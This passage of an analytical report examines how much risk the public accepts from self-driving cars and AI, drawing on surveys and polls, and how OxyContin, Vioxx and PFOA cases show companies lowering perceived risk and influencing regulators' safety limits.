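They then chose an acceptance rate, such as 50%, and used the line to calculate the death rate that would produce it. Suppose that acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for every tenfold rise in the death rate, and that acceptance of self-driving cars is 13 points lower than acceptance of ordinary cars at any given death rate. Self-driving cars would then have to be 10^(13/20), or about 4.5, times as safe to be equally acceptable.

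Respondents in China said self-driving vehicles should be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020), in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and found a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5 compared with 4.7 in China. The ratios for injuries were lower, 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

These ratios compare two levels of risk that people said they would tolerate. They do not mean that people would be content with a self-driving car four or five times as safe as today's drivers, because most people also said that today's roads were too dangerous.

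| Deaths per million people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that half would accept from ordinary cars | 10 | 2.1 |
| Rate that half would accept from self-driving cars | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Actual rate on the roads | 85 | 188 |

Self-driving cars would have to be about 38 times as safe as current traffic in South Korea, and 376 times as safe in China, for half of the participants in each country to accept them. Cars 4.5 times as safe as current Korean traffic would kill about 19 people per million a year, more than eight times the rate that half of the Korean participants would accept.

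The ratios are more believable than the absolute levels. Interviewers recruited participants in parks, shopping malls and bus stations, so the samples were not representative, and people find very small probabilities hard to judge. The rates offered may also have influenced the answers. They ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100,000, the same rate that half of the Koreans would accept from ordinary cars. That may be a coincidence, but some people may have treated the middle of the list as the dividing line. Such an error would affect both groups similarly and largely cancel out in the ratio.

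### Trust at equal safety

Liu, Wang and Vincent also asked why people accept less risk from a machine. They had 292 Chinese students imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver or in a self-driving car, and told them that the driver or car had the average safety record of all human drivers. On ten-point scales, students who imagined the self-driving car trusted it less than the others trusted the human driver (5.4 against 6.4), felt more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0) and found the risk of the trip less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4).

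A statistical analysis attributed the lower acceptance to lower trust rather than to fear. The same pattern appeared among 273 Korean students, although fear also helped explain why they were less willing to ride in the self-driving taxi. In the last study, 120 Koreans were asked about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They accepted its risk almost exactly as much as the earlier group had accepted the human driver's.

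If low trust causes low acceptance, a company could get people to accept its product by gaining their trust, without making the product any safer. Liu, Wang and Vincent come close to recommending this. They suggest explaining how the cars make decisions and telling people about the benefits, and they expect such measures to be critical in the early years, when the cars may not yet be as safe as the public wants. Both measures can be honest, but a company could use them just as well if its car were unsafe.

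But the effect in these studies was small. Trust accounted for about 0.5 points of the difference in acceptance among the Chinese students and 0.2 points among the Koreans, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers measured trust without trying to change it, so they could not show that it affected acceptance. They asked how much students trusted the car's driving performance, and a student who doubted that the car was as safe as the average driver would probably have given a low answer. Lower trust would then partly reflect higher perceived risk, not lower tolerance of risk.

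Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their attitudes to AI. Groups that worried more about AI also saw more serious driving hazards in their communities. How the groups compared AI with human drivers, however, was related to their trust in AI, not to how worried they were. This too is a correlation, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company's campaign to win trust succeeded.

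### Drivers who think they are better than average

People may also demand a very safe machine because they overrate the human it would replace. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% of those asked about self-driving cars said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver, and people who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of Americans.

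A driver who really is that safe would be right to refuse a car only slightly better than average. But most drivers cannot be in the top quarter, so a company might hope to lower the public's demands by correcting drivers' overconfidence. Shariff and colleagues tried this with 1,925 online participants, telling half of them that people tend to overrate themselves, including at driving. On average, that half placed themselves at the 61st percentile for safe driving, compared with the 73rd for the other half. They also demanded less safety from human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly.

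The result suggests that it is hard to talk people out of this part of their caution about machines, at least with a short message. Advertising safety could even backfire. Shariff and colleagues cite research in which people reacted especially badly when a product meant to protect them caused harm. Participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. A company that promised safety may therefore lose more support after an accident than one that promised convenience. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Shariff and colleagues link the growing distrust to highly publicised deaths involving Tesla and Uber vehicles.

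### Opinion about AI since 2021

Nobody has asked a series of questions like Liu, Yang and Xu's about AI in general, so the trend in tolerance has to be inferred from polls on broader attitudes. The longest useful series is Pew's, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The latest survey, of 3,488 adults, ran from 22 to 28 June 2026. The figures for people under 30 come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

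| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, but the large jump in concern came later, between December 2022 and August 2023. That was before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Several developers have since published frameworks and long reports on their safety tests. Over the same period, concern has stayed almost flat among adults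 as a whole and risen by 13 points among the youngest adults.

Gallup's results have changed more. Between 4 and 11 May 2026, Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 adults whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who chose "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The rise reversed most of the earlier fall, which in 2025 could have been cited as evidence that companies were winning the public over. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in the last year, but was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

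The wording of a poll about AI affects the share of positive answers more than which side is larger. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample American surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. The positive share was 9% in the Pew and Gallup polls, which offered a middle answer, and 34% in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that made people choose between more good and more harm in their daily lives. In the Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points from April 2025 according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 65% of Australians also took the negative view, up eight points since 2023.

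Public worry about AI has not fallen, as it should have if developers' safety documents had made people comfortable with it. This suggests the documents have not made the general public more tolerant of risk. But people might have been even more worried without the documents, and few will have read one. They may also be worried about something safety tests do not address, such as jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Someone who now thinks AI is more dangerous could also have come to accept more danger, perhaps because it seems inevitable, and these survey questions do not measure that.

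The public may also not be the main audience for developers' safety messages. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers, investors and safety researchers while reminding everyone else of the danger. She notes that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements. Her case rests on history and a few examples. Pew also found that concern had already jumped before safety frameworks existed, though executives' warnings may have added to it. Still, polls of the public cannot show whether developers have made regulators or corporate customers more tolerant of risk.

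### Growing use and what it says about consent

One could reply that people's behaviour matters more than their answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. It found that 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the question had changed slightly. About a quarter used them daily. In the same survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly. A company could argue that these people complain about AI but have accepted it.

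The argument works best for risks that users can avoid by not using the product. In the same survey, 71% thought the growing use of AI would make their personal information less secure. Many chatbot users must share that concern, and some have presumably decided that the help is worth the risk.

People's use of AI is poor evidence that they accept risks that fall on everyone. If AI destroys jobs or helps someone build a weapon, people who never opened a chatbot will suffer along with those who did. A worried user who gave up a chatbot would lose its benefits without noticeably reducing these dangers, so it is consistent to use AI and want its development to slow down. The survey answers fit this explanation. Among adults, 30% said that chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said that they hurt it, but only 16% expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected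 it to be bad. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI and are also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

Some people also have little choice about using AI. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and 38% of workers use chatbots for their jobs, where a manager or the pace of colleagues may leave them little alternative. The road surveys show that people's behaviour can differ greatly from the risk they say they accept. Roads in South Korea are about 8 times as deadly as half of participants said they would accept from ordinary cars, and roads in China are about 90 times as deadly. People still travel on them because they need to get to work and have no safer road network available. An AI company that uses its user numbers to infer how much risk people accept makes the mistake that Starr's method invites.

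Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. Some of them may tolerate the risk, but others may believe that no politician can do anything about it, or may have barely thought about their answer on extinction. Respondents were not asked whether the risk was acceptable, so "don't care" is only one possible explanation.

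### How much catastrophic risk people would accept

Surveys about AI catastrophe usually measure perceived risk. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, participants rated the likelihood of extinction within a decade or two from 0% to 100%, and how large its impact would be. They also chose between speeding AI up, keeping the current pace, slowing it down and pausing it indefinitely. Those choices don't show how much risk participants accept, because someone who chose to slow down might have thought the risk was 30% and tolerated 10%, or thought it was 1% and tolerated none.

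A small study shows that perceived risk can change within an evening. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction and Kestin raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

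The study had no control group. Some people may have changed their answers because they had thought about the question for an hour or felt they should agree with the speaker. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The result is still a useful reminder that critics compete with companies to shape what people believe. It doesn't show whether people became more or less tolerant of the risk, since someone whose estimate rose from 50% to 70% probably found both figures unacceptable.

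The closest thing to a direct measurement is an Australian survey of 933 people, which Noetel (2026) describes in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human lifespans. And 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. These questions are much more informative than those in most polls on AI because they state a probability and a trade-off.

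The survey answers still do not show the highest risk people would tolerate. The 1% question shows that half of people would refuse a large benefit at that risk, but not whether they would accept it at 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, or how much more risk the other half would accept. The answers also depend on what people took "catastrophe" to mean and what time period they had in mind. The survey's best-known result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, is weaker evidence because the question doesn't ask people to give anything up for that safety. A flight's 1-in-30-million chance of killing a passenger is also a different kind of quantity from the 2% to 12% chance of catastrophe by 2100 that Noetel takes from expert forecasters. The claim that AI is 4,000 times too dangerous depends on converting one into the other.

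No published survey yet gives a sound estimate of how much catastrophic AI risk the public would accept. A better one could adapt the method that Liu, Yang and Xu used for cars. It would define the catastrophe, for instance as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within 20 years, and ask a random sample of adults about probabilities from perhaps 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. Giving different groups different ranges would show whether people were just picking the middle of the list. The questions would also have to vary the benefits of AI, who receives them, and how long the world would wait for them if development slowed.

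Respondents would need to estimate the actual risk separately, so that researchers could tell a change in tolerance from a change in belief. They would also need help with small numbers, such as a picture of one marked dot among 10,000, and a test question to check their understanding. Even a careful survey might find that many people reject every probability on the list. They could hold a firm moral view about gambling with other people's lives, or they could be refusing to take the exercise seriously. Follow-up interviews would be the best way to find out which.

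## Drug companies in trial data, internal documents and court records

Unlike surveys and experiments, lawsuits can sometimes show what a company knew when it described a risk, or what it wanted people to believe, because they force companies to hand over emails, training materials and unpublished data. Some of the fullest records concern two American drugs from the late 1990s, the opioid painkiller OxyContin and the arthritis drug Vioxx. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved both, and both earned billions of dollars while their makers played down harms that had already appeared in company data.

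### A five-sentence letter

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received opioids, as Becker notes in the *BMJ*. Among those 11,882 patients, they found only four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it, or about 1 in 3,000. The letter didn't report doses, length of treatment or what happened after the patients went home. The result may have been right for short hospital stays, but doctors couldn't use it to predict what would happen to someone who took opioids for years for back pain.

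In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues traced the papers that had cited the letter, and the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* gives their results. They found 608 citations by the end of March 2017. Of these, 72% used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment rarely led to addiction, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The second figure is the better measure of misuse, because the letter is fair evidence about inpatients. CBS News quotes a paper that cited the letter for the claim that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale.

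In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) describe a template that Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, gave its sales representatives for answering doctors who worried about addiction. The template cited the Porter and Jick letter and misdescribed how long the patients had taken opioids. The researchers found it in an archive of documents that opioid companies had disclosed in litigation. According to ProMarket, Purdue's promotional material for doctors included the phrase "less than 1 percent" as early as 1997.

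The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, investigated the drug's marketing in *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003). It found the 1% figure in a 1998 promotional video, of which Purdue distributed 15,000 copies, and in a 1999 video that Purdue supplied for doctors' waiting rooms. The FDA told the GAO that nobody had substantiated the figure.

Gupta and colleagues found that academic articles, professional guidelines and non-industry groups also repeated Purdue's claims. One such claim was "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who seems addicted may really be in pain and need more opioids. It came from a report on a single patient, yet in 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people still advised ruling it out before diagnosing addiction. The idea was hard to refute with evidence because it made signs of harm a reason to prescribe more opioids.

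### The label and the sales pitch

Purdue could cite OxyContin's original label, which the FDA approved in 1995. OxyContin releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours, and the label stated that this delay "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Purdue had no clinical study that showed this. FDA officials later told GAO that they had expected slow absorption to deprive abusers of a rush, and had not realised that people could dissolve the tablets and inject them. In July 2001, after reports of addiction and deaths, the FDA approved a new label.

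| Subject | 1995 label | 2001 label |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for abuse | Similar to morphine, but slow absorption believed to reduce it | Similar to morphine, now in a boxed warning; the claim about slow absorption deleted |
| Addiction among patients treated for pain | Rare | Reportedly rare, but no data to establish the true rate |
| Crushed tablets | Could release a potentially toxic dose | Release a potentially fatal dose |
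| Approved use | Moderate to severe pain lasting more than a few days | Moderate to severe pain that needs round-the-clock treatment for an extended period |

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted the details in an *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007) for the US District Court for the Western District of Virginia. Representatives had told some doctors that OxyContin caused no "buzz" and could help "weed out" addicts. They had also said that the oxycodone was harder to extract for injection, although Purdue had recovered about 68% of it in its own study by crushing a tablet, stirring it in water and drawing the liquid through cotton.

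In early 1995 the company obtained market research from focus groups with 40 doctors, some of whom saw the potential for abuse as the drug's biggest drawback. In 1997 its staff noted that many doctors wrongly thought oxycodone was weaker than morphine, and decided to do nothing that might correct them. GAO cites research that oxycodone is twice as potent as morphine, so a company willing to correct errors in either direction would have told the doctors.

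The evidence on withdrawal is more damaging. In March 2000 a medical journal published a study of OxyContin for osteoarthritis that Purdue had funded and its staff had helped write. According to the article, patients on lower doses could stop abruptly if their condition allowed, because no one had reported withdrawal syndrome during planned breaks from the drug. A year before publication, a British affiliate had sent Purdue a list of eight patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms, and a second review in February 2001 listed eleven.

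When an employee asked whether to write up these data or whether that would "add to the current negative press", a supervisor advised against writing them up. Between the second review and the end of June, Purdue gave some of its representatives 10,615 more copies of the article. The British affiliate had acknowledged that some of the symptoms might just have been returning pain, but Purdue could have told doctors about that possibility too.

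In August 2026, *JAMA Internal Medicine* refused to retract the article because the editors saw no fabrication or falsification in the published text, according to Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request, citing no 'falsification'* (2026). One of its authors had signed the petition for retraction but changed his mind, and now calls the article fully accurate. The petitioners argue that the withheld data contradict its conclusion. At least two clinical guidelines cite the article, which doesn't mention the missing patients.

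Purdue Frederick and three executives paid $634.5 million in 2007, according to the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia's *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty* (2007). A prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company's $600 million share equalled 90% of its OxyContin profits during the offence period. Purdue accepted responsibility for its "past misstatements" and said it had since changed its marketing, according to KFF Health News' *Purdue Pharma, Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding OxyContin, Fined $634.5M*.

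Purdue pleaded guilty again in 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* dates the start of one conspiracy to May 2007, the same month as the first plea. Purdue admitted that it had marketed opioids to more than 100 prescribers it had good reason to suspect of diverting them to abusers, misled the Drug Enforcement Administration about this, and paid two doctors to prescribe more. The case provides little evidence of how Purdue described the risk of addiction.

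### The campaign about untreated pain

The claim that addiction was rare lowered perceived risk. A doctor who would prescribe opioids only if fewer than 1 in 100 patients became addicted could believe the claim and start prescribing without raising that limit. A campaign that made untreated pain seem worse could raise the limit.

The campaign began with a real problem. From 1986 the World Health Organization and others reported that doctors were undertreating pain, and in 1995 the American Pain Society urged doctors to check pain as a "fifth vital sign", alongside pulse and blood pressure. *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* describes a 1996 statement in which two pain societies endorsed opioids for some long-term pain not caused by cancer. Many states then passed laws removing sanctions for long-term, high-dose prescribing.

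Purdue did not start this movement, since Texas had passed such a law in 1989, before OxyContin existed. But Purdue paid for much of what followed. GAO counted more than 20,000 pain-related educational programmes that the company funded between 1996 and July 2002. Purdue was also one of only two drug companies that funded pain education by the body that accredits American hospitals. *Pills and the damage done* describes all-expenses-paid seminars that encouraged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia", a word that makes caution about addiction sound like an irrational fear.

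Annual OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002, while those for cancer pain rose from about 250,000 to just over 1 million. Prescribing of other opioids also shifted towards non-cancer pain. The non-cancer share of prescriptions for Duragesic, a rival company's skin patch, rose from 46% to 72%. This suggests that doctors' attitudes to opioids in general changed, so OxyContin's marketing cannot be the whole explanation.

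Some of this increase in tolerance was justified. Dying patients who refuse morphine for fear of addiction suffer for very little reason, and doctors are right to correct that fear. For long-term pain, whether a higher risk is justified depends on how well the drugs work. In 2018 Erin Krebs and colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 240 patients with chronic back pain or arthritis to a year of opioids or other painkillers. The opioids did no better at helping patients function, and caused more side effects. Doctors who had accepted a higher risk of addiction for such patients had therefore probably done so for a smaller benefit than they had thought.

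### Vioxx and the comparison drug

The FDA approved Merck's anti-inflammatory drug Vioxx in 1999. Merck hoped to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs such as naproxen, which can cause ulcers and bleeding. In its VIGOR trial, which Claire Bombardier and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2000, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis received either Vioxx or naproxen for a median of nine months.

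| Outcome | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers, bleeds and similar events, per 100 patient-years | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| The more serious of these events, per 100 patient-years | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Patients who had a heart attack, as published | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Patients who had a heart attack, with three later cases | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The article described heart attacks as less common with naproxen rather than more common with Vioxx. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart by making blood less likely to clot, as aspirin does, so Vioxx only looked dangerous by comparison. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show how much of the difference was due to each drug. But for naproxen to account for the whole published difference, it would have had to prevent three-quarters of heart attacks. Aspirin prevents about a third of non-fatal ones in people at high risk. If naproxen had worked as well,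 the rate without either drug would have been 0.15%, and Vioxx would still have almost tripled it, to 0.4%.

Naproxen was a fair choice for the trial, since many patients would otherwise have taken it or something like it. But Merck compared Vioxx with naproxen when it promoted the benefit to the stomach, and in effect with taking nothing when it discussed the heart. A patient choosing between the two drugs faced about four times the risk of a heart attack with Vioxx, whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them.

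In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter about its promotion of Vioxx. The agency accepted that naproxen might protect the heart, but objected that Merck had presented this as fact and omitted the other reasonable explanation, that Vioxx might promote clots. It also objected to a press release announcing the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". Merck had some support from a 2001 pooled analysis of its trials, in which Marvin Konstam and colleagues, including Merck employees, found no excess of cardiovascular events compared with placebo.

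A later Merck trial removed the uncertainty about naproxen by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. It tested whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years with Vioxx and 0.78 with placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that the VIGOR article had left out three heart attacks, all among patients on Vioxx. The authors replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for cardiovascular events. The cut-off date for stomach events, where Vioxx did better, was a month later.

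### How the safeguards worked

American law subjects drug companies' claims to several checks. A company must get approval before it sells a drug, and proposals to license AI models would copy this requirement. FDA reviewers examine the company's trial data, so they do not have to rely on its published articles. Its advertising must give a truthful and balanced account of the drug's benefits and risks. After approval, the FDA continues to monitor the drug's safety, and the company must send the agency its promotional material at the time of first use.

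The FDA's reviewers judged OxyContin quite accurately in 1995. One concluded that it was as good as ordinary oxycodone and wrote, "I would not allow a 'better' claim." The agency's advertising staff also questioned a line in the launch materials about "fewer peaks and valleys" in patients' blood levels, and Purdue said it had deleted the line. But in 1998 a pharmacist hired by Purdue used a misleading graph to teach its sales managers the same claim. From 1999 the company let some new representatives draw their own graphs during training. The FDA could check brochures but had no practical way to hear what representatives told doctors.

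The FDA could not check all the promotional material it received. In 2001 it received about 34,000 pieces, and in fiscal year 2002 it had 39 staff positions to oversee all drug promotion, roughly one for every 870 pieces. Companies generally did not need approval before using the material. Purdue never submitted its original 1998 OxyContin video. It submitted a revised version in February 2001, which the FDA did not review until GAO asked about it in October 2002. The agency then found that the video appeared to minimise OxyContin's risks. In January 2003 it sent Purdue a warning letter about two journal advertisements, and Purdue ran a correction for three months. By then doctors were writing more than 7 million OxyContin prescriptions a year.

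Access to the data worked better for Vioxx. The FDA had received reports of the three missing heart attacks and included them in papers it published for a meeting of its advisers in February 2001, more than four years before the journal told its readers. But the FDA could not simply order Merck to change the label, which did not include the VIGOR results until April 2002. In 2007, after both scandals, Congress gave the agency the power to require such changes.

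Some patients might still reasonably have chosen Vioxx, such as those with healthy hearts and a history of bleeding ulcers. For every 1,000 patient-years in VIGOR, it prevented about eight serious stomach events and was associated with five or six extra heart attacks. In February 2005, after the danger had become public, the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return to the market. *The New York Times* reported that ten of the voters had worked as consultants for makers of such drugs, and that the others had voted 14 to 8 against. The eight without those ties who voted in favor still thought that some patients should be able to accept the risk once they knew about it.

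### The four questions

Neither company's message reflected a fall in actual risk, although Vioxx did reduce one harm while increasing another. Purdue later introduced a tablet that was harder to crush. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* attributes this change to commercial pressure. Independent counts of harm were poor for years. The DEA had verified 146 deaths involving OxyContin in 2000 and 2001, but GAO found the data too unreliable to test whether abuse had followed the drug's availability.

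Perceived risk probably fell among doctors, but the court records contain no before-and-after measurement. Purdue recorded some doctors' fears in focus groups in 1995, but nobody asked those doctors the same questions five years later.

Official tolerance for opioid risk rose as state laws and professional guidance loosened. Merck, by contrast, denied that Vioxx caused heart attacks and never asked anyone to accept more of them, so Vioxx is a case of lowered perceived risk rather than higher tolerance.

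The best evidence that Purdue caused some of the change comes from comparing states. A few required doctors to write opioid prescriptions on triplicate forms, with one copy for the state. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* cites internal Purdue research suggesting that these forms discouraged doctors from prescribing strong opioids. Abby Alpert and colleagues found that OxyContin use was much lower in the triplicate states and that overdose deaths grew more slowly there. They concluded that the drug's introduction and marketing played a leading part in the rise in deaths. Their comparison cannot separate the effect of Purdue's messages from the effect of introducing a potent, easily crushed drug.

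Individual plaintiffs had much less success. *Opinion and Order*, Judge James Jones's 2007 ruling accepting the guilty pleas, lists case after case in which patients failed to prove that Purdue's misbranding had caused their injuries. In one, the doctor testified that a better warning would not have changed the decision to prescribe. This is compatible with Alpert's finding, since marketing can increase prescribing across a state even when no one can tell which prescriptions it caused.

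Litigation is better at revealing what a company knew and intended. The emails about the withdrawal data are stronger evidence of both than any survey or clinical trial could be. But they do not show what everyone in the company knew. The three Purdue executives pleaded guilty to an offence that did not require knowledge of the misbranding, and Jones decided against prison because the government had not proved that they knew about it.

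Court records are also poor evidence of how typical Purdue and Merck were, because prosecutors and plaintiffs pursue companies whose products have done obvious damage. The FDA's letters give a rough idea of the rest of the industry. In 2000 it sent 75 letters about lesser promotional violations to 46 drug makers, but only four of the more serious warning letters. Roxane Laboratories, which made a rival opioid, received four of the lesser letters between 1993 and 1995, while the maker of Avinza, another rival, had received none by late 2003. Misleading promotion was evidently common. The letters can't show how many of those companies also hid data, because the FDA based them on promotion it had seen.

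## Chemical companies in exposure limits and emissions data

Regulators often express their tolerance for a chemical as a single number, the concentration that people may drink or breathe. Changes in that number are easier to track than the change in doctors' attitudes to opioids. American chemical plants have also had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so outsiders can check whether companies that joined the industry's safety programme became cleaner than those that did not.

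### PFOA in the water near Parkersburg

DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The chemical hardly breaks down in nature and stays in human blood for years. Some of it reached local drinking water. In 1991 DuPont adopted an internal guideline of 1 part per billion for PFOA in the community's water. *The Lawyer Who Became DuPont's Worst Nightmare* (Nathaniel Rich, *The New York Times Magazine*, 2016) reports that the company found about three times that level in one local district's water the same year and did not disclose the finding to the public.

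Rich also reports that DuPont announced a review of the 1 ppb figure after learning that a lawyer for the residents was preparing a new lawsuit. A team of DuPont staff, government scientists and outside consultants then settled on a screening level of 150 ppb for West Virginia in 2002. Toxicologists working for the residents had proposed 0.2 ppb.

The federal values in the table come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Because DuPont's guideline was 1 ppb, the third column also gives each value as a multiple of it.

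| Year | Value | PFOA in drinking water (ppb) | Multiple of the 2024 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | DuPont's internal guideline | 1 | 250 |
| 2002 | EPA's temporary trigger for replacement water | 14 | 3,500 |
| 2002 | West Virginia's screening level | 150 | 37,500 |
| 2006 | EPA's new trigger for replacement water | 0.5 | 125 |
| 2009 | EPA's provisional health advisory | 0.4 | 100 |
| 2016 | EPA's lifetime health advisory, for PFOA and the related chemical PFOS combined | 0.07 | 17.5 |
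| 2024 | EPA's enforceable national limit | 0.004 | 1 |

These values served different purposes. The triggers determined when DuPont had to supply residents with water from another source, the advisories were not binding, and the 2024 limit binds public water systems across the country. But the 2006 trigger replaced the 150 ppb level for the same purpose around the same plant, so those two are directly comparable, and the 2006 trigger was 300 times lower. The 2024 limit is about the lowest concentration that laboratories can measure reliably, and EPA's health goal for PFOA is zero. In May 2025 the agency said it would keep the limit but planned to move the deadline for meeting it from 2029 to 2031.

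A company may build a wide safety margin into its own guideline, and a later review can have good reasons to loosen it. Much of the evidence behind the strictest federal values also appeared after 2002. But the review began when the old figure had become a legal danger to DuPont, and DuPont staff took part in it.

The best evidence on actual harm came from three epidemiologists whom DuPont and the residents jointly chose as part of a settlement. In 2011 and 2012 they reported probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

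### Limits for workplace air

DuPont also had a part in the workplace limit for PFOA. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) used committee records to list who had drafted the evidence for various limits, and they list Gerald Kennedy, a DuPont employee, for PFOA. The committee belonged to the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a voluntary professional body with no formal ties to government. Its threshold limit values are concentrations in air to which it believes nearly all workers can be exposed daily without harm. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost all of the 1968 values became enforceable across the United States, and many other countries also relied on the ACGIH's values.

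Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, reviewed ACGIH's published justifications for its 1986 limits. They judged that unpublished communications from companies had been important for 89 substances, and that the committee had relied on such communications alone for another 15. Together these made up more than a sixth of the substances with limits. Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that other experts would have identified a slightly different set. They could find written copies of far less than half of the unpublished material, and a former chairman, Herbert Stokinger, told them that some of it had arrived by telephone. From 1970, representatives of Dow and DuPont also took the main responsibility for documenting limits on their own companies' products.

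Two documents suggest how some companies used this access. According to a memo that Castleman and Ziem quote, a DuPont subcommittee in 1966 discussed the importance of reporting data to ACGIH, particularly where the company felt that a limit was too low. A company that wanted accurate limits would have been equally keen to report data where a limit was too high. In 1975 Hervey Elkins, a Massachusetts health official, complained in his letter of retirement from the committee that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action. His example was ethylene glycol. The committee's limit was 100 parts per million (ppm), a concentration that volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or seconds. Elkins was only one witness, but the pattern he described matches the gap between DuPont's private guideline for PFOA and the 150 ppb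 screening level.

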